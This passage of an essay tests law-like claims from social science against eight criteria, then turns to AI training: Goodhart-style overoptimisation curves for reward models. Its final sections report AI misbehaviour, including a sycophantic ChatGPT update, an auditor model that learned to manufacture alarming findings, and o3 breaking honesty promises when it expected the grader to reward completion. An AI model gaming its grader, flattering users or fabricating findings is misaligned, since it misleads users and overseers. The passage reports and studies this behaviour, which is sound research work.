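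The most sensitive parameters included how much capital industry needs per unit of output, how long that capital lasts and how much of industry's output people consume. An example with round numbers shows why small changes in these have such a large effect. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and lasts 15 years. People consume 45% of output, 22% goes to farms and services, and the remaining 33% becomes new capital. Then capital grows each year by

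33%/3 − 1/15 = 11% − 6.7% = 4.3%

Now make capital 10% less productive and 10% shorter-lived, and raise consumption by 10% to 49.5%, which leaves 28.5% for investment. The growth rate becomes

28.5%/3.3 − 1/13.5 = 8.6% − 7.4% = 1.2%

Capital that would have doubled in 16 years now takes 56 years to double. The growth rate is the small difference between two larger numbers, so modest changes in both can nearly eliminate it.

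The team could fairly answer that a world growing this slowly is close to what the book recommended. But the book had predicted collapse without a major change in the system, and consuming 49.5% of output instead of 45% is not a major change. The result therefore counts against the team's confidence that only deliberate limits on growth could prevent a collapse, but not against overshoot itself.

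Heath and colleagues ran World3 a million times, each time drawing every parameter at random from a range around its original value. Where the original data were too thin to give a range, they chose one. The numbers varied widely, and by the middle of this century the standard deviation of population across runs was about 1.5 billion, compared with a peak of about 7 billion in the standard run. Yet more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline.

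This is compatible with the earlier result because Heath and colleagues varied each parameter independently, so the errors were rarely all in the same direction. If each of three parameters has a standard deviation of 10%, the chance that all three are off by at least 10% in the direction that slows growth is only about 0.4%. But in a real economy, such changes could easily happen together. A country that grows richer and older may consume more and invest less at the same time.

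Varying a model's parameters also cannot reveal a mistake in its structure. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no separate renewable resources, so industry depends on a stock that can only shrink. They think this makes collapse nearly certain. Even a million runs would all leave out solar and wind power, so they would not be independent pieces of evidence about a world that has them.

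### Fifty years of data

Several researchers have compared the model with what happened after 1972. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared three scenarios with data up to 2000 and found that the standard run matched best. He reached a similar conclusion in 2014 with data up to 2010, and thought a collapse might be near.

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared a later version of World3 with more recent data. The closest matches were a run with twice the resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and a run with very rapid technological progress, in which growth ends but population does not collapse. The run in which society deliberately stabilises itself fitted worst. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) also reports that the trends remain close to several scenarios at once.

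Heath and colleagues' own comparison runs from 1970 to 2017. Industrial output and food per person stayed close to the standard run, and population was about 11% higher. But much more of the non-renewable resources remained than in the standard run, even on a low estimate of the original stock. This is the most important mismatch, because the shrinking stock of resources is what causes the collapse in that run. (They used only fossil fuels to represent resources, so the comparison is rough.)

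The good matches are much weaker evidence than they seem. The scenarios hardly differ until growth is about to end, so data from the years of growth cannot show which one the world is following. Similarly, the town's water use from year 1 to year 4 is 125, 156, 195 and 244 whether its reservoir holds 500 units or 1,000. Someone who initially thought the two sizes equally likely should still think so after four years of perfect agreement. Heath and colleagues make the same point about World3, noting that a simple exponential curve would also have matched population and industrial output. Anyone who extrapolates a trend in AI performance faces this difficulty too.

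The town could learn more by measuring the water level than by studying how much water it uses. Similarly, a better test of World3 would check the steps that are supposed to lead to the collapse. In the standard run, the share of capital that goes into obtaining resources has to rise well before industrial output falls. A rise in that share would be a warning, but if it stayed flat while output kept growing, that would count against the standard run long before 2100.

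The 1992 sequel also gave dates that can be tested, although the team still did not regard them as exact. According to Nordhaus, food per person in its baseline peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. The actual food supply per person kept growing. The baseline also had industrial output per person peaking around 2010, which did not happen. The baseline was therefore too pessimistic about when growth would end, though these errors don't refute the idea of overshoot.

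*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023), the latest update of World3, adjusted the model's parameters by computer to match recent data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but its peaks are higher and come a few years later. Obsant's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* quotes the paper's conclusion that the collapse occurs between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion. The better fit does little to support such a precise date, because the data all come from the period of growth and barely constrain the total stock of resources, on which the date heavily depends. If growth continues past 2030, another recalibration could move the peaks again, much as the Technocrats kept postponing the collapse of the price system.

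### What lasted

The idea of overshoot has survived because it does not depend on World3. Fishing fleets can keep growing after the fish have begun to decline, since boats take years to build and owners are reluctant to scrap them. Deer without predators can strip their range so badly that it supports fewer deer afterwards. Whether overshoot occurs depends on how fast the user grows, how large the stock is and how long the response takes, and people can often measure all of these in a particular case. Measuring them for the whole world is much harder, with one number for all its resources and another for all its pollution.

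The team also helped establish simulation as a way to state assumptions openly. It argued that politicians already rely on models of the world but keep them in their heads, where nobody can check them. *The Limits to Growth* presented a written model that anyone could inspect and correct, and critics did so. The Sussex group added technical progress, Vermeulen and de Jongh changed three numbers, and Heath and colleagues rewrote the published program in a modern language more than forty years later. Even Nordhaus, interviewed in Oltmans's *Debate sobre el crecimiento* (1975), credited the MIT group with trying to make the problem explicit and quantitative. The sequel was less open, and Nordhaus had to work out its equations from a computer program that the team gave him.

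Nordhaus later built world models of his own. In the early 1990s he introduced DICE, which joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Production releases carbon dioxide, which accumulates in the air and slowly warms the planet, and the warming reduces production. The model calculates the path of emission cuts that gives people the greatest total benefit over time, giving later benefits less weight. In 2018 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer, and VoxEU's *How we create and destroy growth* connects the award to the question of how to limit climate change without stopping growth.

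DICE has stocks, flows and long delays, much like World3. It also includes steady technological improvement and lets people respond to a problem before it becomes a disaster, two features that Nordhaus and other economists had found missing from the earlier models. Bardi notes that Nordhaus had accused Forrester of lacking humility for simulating a whole century, and then simulated a century himself. DICE also lacks data it needs, because its recommendations depend on how much damage several degrees of warming would do to a modern economy, which nobody has yet observed.

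## Tests for law-like claims, drawn from the six cases

None of the six attempts found a law of society as exact as the laws of physics, but some found relations that people still rely on, such as the decline of trade with distance. A law-like claim can therefore be useful even if it is much less exact than a law of physics, but it has to be more than a coincidence.

### Laws outside physics

Philosophers traditionally divided true generalisations into laws, which have no exceptions, and accidents. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that most useful generalisations in fields such as economics and biology are neither. His example of an accident is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes. This may be true, but putting a penny in the pocket won't turn it into a dime. He argues that a relation's value for explanation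 depends on whether it is invariant under intervention.

An intervention, in this sense, must not affect the outcome except through the variable it changes. To test whether barometer readings cause storms, a researcher could choose readings at random and nail the needle in place. The choice must be random because if the researcher set the needle low only on days when the air pressure was falling, low readings would still seem to cause storms.

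Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined a driver measuring how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. The driver can use this relation to choose a speed on a flat, dry road, but it fails on a hill, in a headwind or after a change to the engine. The laws of thermodynamics hold through all of these changes. A claim about society can also be useful within a limited domain. Woodward thinks that if the Phillips curve had held under government intervention in the United States from 1870 to 1970 and at no other time, it would still have explained American unemployment in that century.

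It is therefore more useful to ask under which changes a relation still holds than to ask whether it is a law. The six cases suggest eight tests.

1. *Measurement.* Can people measure the quantities independently of the theory?
2. *Chance.* Do the data scatter as much as the claim itself implies?
3. *New data.* Does the claim beat a simple rival on data it has not seen?
4. *Sensitivity.* Does the conclusion survive small changes in the assumptions?
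5. *Control.* Does the relation hold when people act on it?
6. *Mechanism.* Does some mechanism explain the form of the relation and its domain?
7. *Premises.* If the claim is a theorem, do real systems meet its premises, and does it exclude anything that might happen?
8. *Precision.* Is the claim's precision in proportion to the number of independent observations?

### Measurement and chance

Measurement matters because if a theorist can redefine a quantity to suit the data, the data cannot contradict the theory. Richardson, for example, changed the meaning of *x* in his arms race equations within three years.

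Measurement is rarely free of theory, however. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, notes that a theory yields predictions only together with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions of the test. Suppose a psychologist predicts that social fear affects how people see, and finds no effect. The theory may be false, or the questionnaire may not measure social fear. The gravity law is a harder case, because economists can't observe multilateral resistance directly and have to calculate it from the theory. That seems acceptable, since they start from data on incomes, distances and trade that others can check.

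Quetelet's crime figures teach the test of chance, because the number of accused varied far more than a constant probability allows.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) applies a similar test to power laws. Researchers often claim a power law because their data form a straight line on logarithmic scales, but other distributions can look straight too. In the recommended procedure, a researcher first fits a power law to the data above some minimum size, then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law and counts how many lie further from their own best-fitting power law than the real data do from theirs. If a tenth or fewer do, the researcher rules out the power law. The last step is to compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve.

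Clauset and his co-authors tried this on 24 data sets that people had thought followed power laws. Seven failed the second step. Of the 17 that passed, only the frequency of words in *Moby Dick* was a truly convincing power law.

A set of 115 wars passed the test, while 19,302 Californian earthquakes failed it, although earthquakes are a standard example of a power law. Wars don't necessarily follow the law more closely, because small departures that show up among thousands of earthquakes are nearly impossible to detect among 115 wars. A log-normal distribution is also plausible for the wars. The two distributions hardly differ within the range of the data, but they can give very different chances of a war larger than any so far.

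### New data

World3 matched decades of growth, but a simple exponential curve would have too. A successful prediction is good evidence for a theory only if the prediction would probably have failed if the theory were wrong. Meehl imagines a theory of climate that predicts rain sometime next April. Nobody would be impressed when it rained. If the theory correctly predicted rain on exactly seven days, that might be luck. But if it also correctly predicted which seven days, and roughly how many inches of rain would fall on each, people would have to take it seriously.

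The Phillips curve did fairly well on new data. From 1949 to 1957 the curve, drawn from data before 1914, missed wage growth by 1.1 percentage points on average, while a simple rule that wages will grow as fast this year as they did last year missed by 2.8. The curve had the advantage of using recent unemployment figures, with a delay that Phillips chose after seeing these years. Yet the trade-off between inflation and unemployment failed as a guide to policy. Success on new data is evidence that a relation is real, but not that it will survive a change of policy.

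The Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), was an unusually careful test of social prediction. It used a study of 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. By the time the child was nine, researchers had collected 12,942 variables per family by interviewing parents, teachers and children and testing the children at home. The organisers then asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Each team received the outcomes for half the families and predicted the rest. The organisers kept the final set of answers secret, so no team could adjust its model to fit them.

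They scored the predictions by

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of giving everyone the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average for every child scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than from guessing the average, because √0.8 is 0.89. A model with just four variables did almost as well. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that he was really surprised, because he had expected machine learning and such rich data to do better.

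The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. A cleverer algorithm would therefore probably not have helped much. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded data are identical, which no algorithm can reduce without different data. To find its sources, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. One girl had struggled at school after her father died, but his death came after the last of the data used for prediction. A boy's grades had dropped in the one term that counted, when he was attending an online school from the basement and often playing video games. Learning error comes from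 poor estimates of the average outcome for each kind of person. It is hard to avoid with so many variables, since even 12,942 yes-or-no answers would allow 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

These results come from six outcomes in one study. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* also cautions that the scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare, because 6% of families were evicted while 23% of caregivers took part in job training. Other kinds of data may predict better. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that essays by people born in Britain in 1958 gave predictions about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessment. National totals are also easier to predict than individual lives, because much of the individual variation averages out, as it did in Quetelet's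 forecast of French trials.

### Sensitivity

Slight changes to three parameters averted the collapse in World3. A conclusion that depends on such small differences in parameter values needs much better data than the team had.

Wars again complicate the test. Meehl, following the chemist Irving Langmuir, distinguishes processes in which small differences cancel out from processes in which they grow, as when a slight lean to one side starts an avalanche. Wars are of the second kind, so the size of any one war is unpredictable, even though the distribution of sizes that Richardson described is predictable. The test should therefore apply to the conclusion drawn from a model, since a model can support a robust conclusion even when small differences change its detailed predictions.

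### Control, and predictions that change the outcome

The Phillips curve is the standard example of a relation that failed when governments acted on it. Whether a relation holds can also depend on the action taken. Poisson's records of French juries could be used to predict the effect of requiring a larger majority, but not the effect of milder penalties.

Sometimes a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to them. A prediction can fulfil itself, as when a website shows people a video because it predicts they will watch it. It can also defeat itself, as when many drivers take a road because an app predicts light traffic there.

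In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that Morgenstern's objection is not fatal. If the outcome lies within fixed limits and depends continuously on the published prediction, at least one prediction will come true after people have reacted to it. Suppose the delay on a road, in minutes, is

actual delay = 30 − 0.5 × predicted delay

A forecast of a 30-minute delay keeps drivers away, so the actual delay is 15 minutes. A 10-minute forecast attracts drivers and leads to a 25-minute delay, while a 20-minute forecast turns out to be correct.

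The app could find this forecast by publishing each day's delay as the forecast for the next. Starting from a forecast of 30, the delays would be 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. But suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so that the delay is 50 minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 20 would still come true, but starting from 22 the delays would be 17, 24.5 and 13.25, moving further from 20 each time. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions, a model repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced will settle down if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

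Forecasts that come true can still be useless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however people react, but that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a rating agency might be so influential that each firm's chance of survival is whatever the agency says it is. If it gave every firm a 50% chance, about half would survive and the ratings would look accurate, but investors could not use them to decide which firms to avoid. The agency would be right about every firm if it gave them all 100%, or if it gave them all 0%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call making predictions accurate by influencing outcomes steering, in contrast to learning. An accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

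*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating all this as Goodhart's law. The two overlap, but a forecast can change an outcome even when nobody has made it a target. This effect also complicates the test of new data. If a warning about an AI system leads its developer to fix the fault, the warning has succeeded even though the predicted failure never happens. Anyone who defends a failed forecast in this way needs evidence that people acted differently because of it, since otherwise the same defence could excuse any failed prediction of disaster.

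### Mechanisms and theorems

The gravity law shows what a mechanism adds, because deriving it from how people spend their money revealed the missing influence of third countries.

Richardson's statistics of wars, however, were useful for decades without a mechanism. Haavelmo's driver can likewise use the throttle without knowing how an engine works, but cannot tell when the relation between throttle and speed will break down. Knowing the mechanism can show when a relation may break down, as research on escalation did for the largest civil wars.

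Ashby's law of requisite variety illustrates both parts of the test for theorems. It excludes something, since it sets a minimum number of outcomes, but Ashby had no counts from which to calculate that minimum for Hitler's Germany. Quetelet's principle that constant causes have constant effects excluded nothing, since no failed forecast could count against it.

A theorem can be useful even when its premises are only approximately true. Linear programming assumes strict proportionality, which is not quite true even in a refinery, but refineries use the method profitably because the error is small and their managers can check the results. The assumption is much less accurate for a national economy. People who apply a theorem should therefore ask how far the real system departs from the premises, and whether a departure of that size would change the conclusion.

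### Counting independent observations

Richardson's four points could not support his exact spending threshold for the start of the arms race.

Counting the observations is not always so easy. Economists have collected 2,700 estimates of how distance affects trade, but many of these presumably rely on the same countries' statistics. If each pair of *n* estimates has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

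*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand estimates are worth about ten independent ones, and ten thousand are worth hardly any more. A million runs of World3 have the same weakness, since they all share one structure.

### How the cases score

The table applies the tests to each attempt, with Richardson's two projects in separate columns. "Not stated" means the claim came with no account of how much chance variation to expect, and a dash means the test does not apply.

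| Test | Quetelet's constant crime rates | Arms race equations | Statistics of wars | Gravity law for trade | Phillips's 1958 curve | National planning by computer | World3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurement | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| 2. Chance | No | Not stated | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | – | Not stated |
| 3. New data | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested | No |
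| 4. Sensitivity | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| 5. Control | No | Untested | Untested | Partly | No | No | Untested |
| 6. Mechanism | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Premises | – | – | – | Partly | – | No | – |
| 8. Precision | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |

These scores are judgements, and some depend on the version of the claim. The gravity law scores well in its modern form, but in 1962 it had no accepted mechanism. The Phillips curve would score better if it included expected inflation.

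The gravity law and the statistics of wars do best, and both are fairly modest claims about things that many people can count. Across all the cases, most of the fitted numbers went out of date, and no country runs its economy from a control room. People mostly kept general patterns and methods. The patterns include the heavy tail of war sizes, the fall of trade with distance, and overshoot after a late response. The methods include comparing rates, linear programming and filtering.

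A vague claim can last a long time without being of much use, partly because it is hard to refute. "Trade falls with distance" would hold whether the exponent were 0.3 or 1.5, so it is harder to refute than a claim that gives a particular number.

There are exceptions in both directions. The exponent for trade has averaged close to 1 in data going back to 1870, and Poisson's fitted numbers led to the right answer about juries. Central banks do steer whole economies to some extent, although they pursue only one or two goals and constantly correct themselves. But some shapes did not last. Few people now regard the average man as an ideal, and Richardson's arms race equations are now used mainly for teaching.

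### Are famous failures a fair sample?

One could object that Technocracy and World3 are famous partly because they failed, while a successful physics of society soon gets another name. Nobody calls traffic engineers or epidemiologists social physicists, yet epidemiologists have a simple and useful threshold for when an epidemic shrinks. If each infected person would infect four others in a population with no immunity, the epidemic shrinks once more than three-quarters of people are immune, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case.

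Six cases cannot show how often law-like claims fail. The 24 data sets that Clauset and colleagues tested are a better sample for one kind of claim, that data follow a power law, because they came from many fields and were not chosen as failures. The power law was ruled out for seven, convincing for one and somewhere in between for 16. But the tests in this section do not depend on the failure rate. For example, four data points are too few to establish an exact threshold, even if most such thresholds turn out to be right. Epidemic models also fit the general pattern, because people who hear that cases will soar may stay at home, which makes forecasts of case numbers less dependable than the epidemic threshold.

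### Would strict tests reject good theories too early?

A strict reviewer in 1962 might have rejected the gravity law for trade because nobody derived it from consumer demand until 1979. Meehl lists five traditions in clinical psychology that he expected to last, including psychological testing and behaviour therapy, and notes that all of them developed with very little use of significance tests. Psychoanalysis, also on his list, is a less reassuring example because its claims are so hard to refute. He also admits that he would not give up his own genetic theory of schizophrenia after one failed prediction, since the psychological test used to check it might be at fault.

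Meehl's patience is reasonable as long as little depends on the theory. The tests are better for deciding how much to risk on a claim than for deciding whether anyone may work on it. An untested theory can justify an experiment, but not a project the size of the planned Soviet computer network. If waiting could allow an irreversible failure, even a weakly supported claim can justify a small precaution, though not certainty that the failure will happen.

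### What changes with AI systems

Researchers can copy an AI model, rerun it and look inside it, which makes the test of chance much easier. To measure irreducible error directly, Lundberg and colleagues would have needed many children with identical data, but with 12,942 variables there are practically none. An AI researcher can give the same model the same task a thousand times and see how much the results vary. Sensitivity is also easier to test, because researchers can change one setting and retrain a small model. They can also write new tasks, provided they make sure the training data did not include similar ones.

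The tests of control and mechanism become only partly easier with AI models. Researchers can change a model and observe the effect, but they cannot rerun how companies and users react to rankings, tests and forecasts. They can also inspect a model more completely than a voter, down to every number inside it, but they may still not understand how those numbers produce its behaviour.

Copying a model does little for the remaining tests. It doesn't help researchers agree on how to measure deception, and it can't make a theorem's premises true. It can even encourage false precision. Researchers can learn a lot about one model from a thousand runs, but those runs are closer to a single observation of how AI models behave in general. Models from different companies often share training methods and data, so a dozen models may provide fewer than twelve independent observations.

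Researchers also cannot copy a system that does not exist yet, but they can simulate the step from present to future models by fitting a claim only to models released before a certain date and checking its predictions against later ones. Success would be evidence that the claim holds a little way beyond the data, but this evidence would be weaker for models much more capable than those tested.

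## An equation for over-optimising a proxy in AI training

A pair of equations for Goodhart's law, which three OpenAI researchers published in 2022, is the claim about how AI systems fail that most resembles a law of physics. The equations describe how the real quality of a language model's answers changes as training optimises harder for an imperfect measure of quality.

### Training against a stand-in for human judgement

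Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and asking people to judge every attempt during training would be slow and expensive. Developers instead ask people to pick the better of two answers, many times over. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores answers, until the answers people preferred usually score higher. The score then replaces human judgement in training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022.

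Developers can use the score in two main ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The score is only a proxy for what people want. Suppose the longer answer in each pair was usually better because it was more informative. The reward model may then score long answers higher in general. Optimising a little for that score makes answers more informative, but optimising too hard fills them with padding. Something similar seems to have happened with a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their mistakes, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Reinforcement Learning 101* attributes this behaviour to a training process that did not distinguish agreeable answers from helpful ones.

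### The two curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without human judges. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers, which typically rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

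The distance *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, averaged over the optimised model's answers. If each answer has become 20 times likelier, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

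If *R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model, the two curves are

best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The constant *a* reflects how quickly quality improves early on, and *b* reflects how much over-optimisation reduces the gain. Both constants differ between the two methods.

*R* peaks where its derivative with respect to *d* is zero. For best-of-*n* sampling, the derivative is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gain is *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, so the peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where the gain is *bd*.

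The table gives a worked example of best-of-*n* sampling, using the made-up values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Answers sampled | Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The curve peaks at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. It is so flat there that stopping at 100 answers loses only 6% of the maximum gain. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so a developer who picks the best of many samples runs little risk of serious over-optimisation under this curve.

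Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when *d* is 4.5 and falls to zero when *d* is 12.2. These distances can't be compared with those in the table, because reinforcement learning produces far more divergence for the same improvement. Some of the changes it makes to a model may not affect quality or the score.

### How well the curves did

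The researchers tried various formulas before choosing these two, so the good fit proves little by itself. But the best-of-*n* formula also passed an out-of-sample test. They chose it using at most 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The extension only raised *d* from about 2.4 to 3.2, but neither Richardson's arms race equations nor World3 passed a test like this.

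The constant *b* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew larger, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using a language model of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion hardly changed the peak, though they tried only those two sizes.

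They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This is a practical problem because developers see the proxy score at every step of ordinary training. Without an independent measure of quality, developers can't tell from a rising proxy score whether quality has already peaked.

### Why quality falls

Noise is the simplest explanation for a disappointing result, but independent noise that follows a bell curve cannot explain the second half of the curve, where quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of score adds half a point of quality on average. Other variances change that rate but never make it negative.

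Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Length, for example, may be a good sign of quality among ordinary answers but not among the extremely long ones that only strong optimisation produces. This also explains why larger proxies did better, if they learned rules that hold for a wider range of answers.

Rare but enormous errors could also make true quality fall, and the researchers' proof about noise doesn't cover them. For example, a reward model might be perfect except for a fault that one answer in 1,000 triggers, which adds a random amount of up to 1,000 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of one point, taking the highest-scoring of 10 answers gains 1.5 points of quality on average, and taking the highest-scoring of 100 gains 2.3. With 1,000 answers the gain is only 1.2, and with 10,000 it is almost nothing, because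 the winner is nearly always an answer of ordinary quality that triggered the fault.

In this example, quality falls back to its starting level and stays there, whereas in the equations of Gao and colleagues it keeps falling without limit. The two curves can look very similar until well past the peak, so data from around the peak can't show how much damage extreme optimisation would do. In the same way, data from years of growth could not show which of World3's projected futures would happen.

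### Later results and proofs

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that Rafailov and others found the same shape in 2024 with methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues themselves asked how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. They proved that if gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed

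σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

Here *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot increase the maximum possible gain. With 100,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1%, this happens at a divergence of about 7.6. But *p* is an idealised quantity that a developer would struggle to measure, so the formula gives no exact stopping point. The formula also limits the gain but does not imply that quality must fall afterwards.

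By the same reasoning, average quality can drop by at most √2 × *d* standard deviations. The curves of Gao and colleagues eventually fall faster than that, so they cannot hold at every distance if gold scores follow a bell curve. The reinforcement learning curve probably also fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. Both failures may be harmless in practice, but the equations hold only over a limited range of distances.

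Aouad and colleagues tested their result with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an *R*² of 0.992 and a plain logarithm had 0.990, so the data from those ten models hardly favour the square root. The slow growth is the more dependable finding, and it persisted even when a third of the labels contradicted the gold scores.

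In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers feedback that is systematically wrong for a fraction α of inputs, with a bias of strength ε. He proves that any learning method needs a number of samples exponential in αε² to tell apart two possible goals that differ only on those inputs. With information about where the feedback is unreliable, a method needs only about 1/(αε²) questions.

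The subtitle of his paper, "Why the Gap Always Wins", overstates the theorem, which includes a way to overcome the gap. The exponential bound is also weakest for the rare and subtle errors that the paper emphasises. If the biased fraction halves, the bound falls to its square root, for example from a million samples to a thousand. The result is a good reason to look for where human judges are unreliable, but it does not predict the shape of a training curve.

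### Newer models and real people

None of these curves measures human judgement. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A gold reward model and its proxies may also make similar mistakes, which would make the proxies look safer than they are. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues still leave human preferences to future work. They also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training the language model.

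Training has since changed. Lambert reports that big training runs now use about a million environments, and that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing power than the initial training on text. Much of this reinforcement learning rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct number or code that passes its tests. These rewards are still proxies, since code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

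More recent models still exploit weak rewards. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under two rewards that scored each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to describe conclusions it had not established. A reward that compared two investigations worked better, and with half the training devoted to calibration, results improved steadily over three passes through the data. The experiment does not test the equations, but one would expect steady improvement if a better proxy moves the peak further away.

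### Learning to please the grader

The curves assume that a model finds the reward's weaknesses by accident. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once models could actively manipulate the proxy. *Reward-seeking*, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, is a step towards such manipulation. It is hard to detect because the model behaves exactly as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

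In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They did not put this information in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

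Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance does not plausibly explain the change. The late version already broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 9% is the striking result. The model became honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

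The same shift appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. The documents in these evaluations concerned harmless matters such as the style of quotation marks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the model's leanings changed comparatively little during training. A separate experiment used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. The documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

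All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one company's training run of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this does not refute the finding about o3, but it counts against a law that reinforcement learning always makes models more reward-seeking.

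### Why a trait spreads

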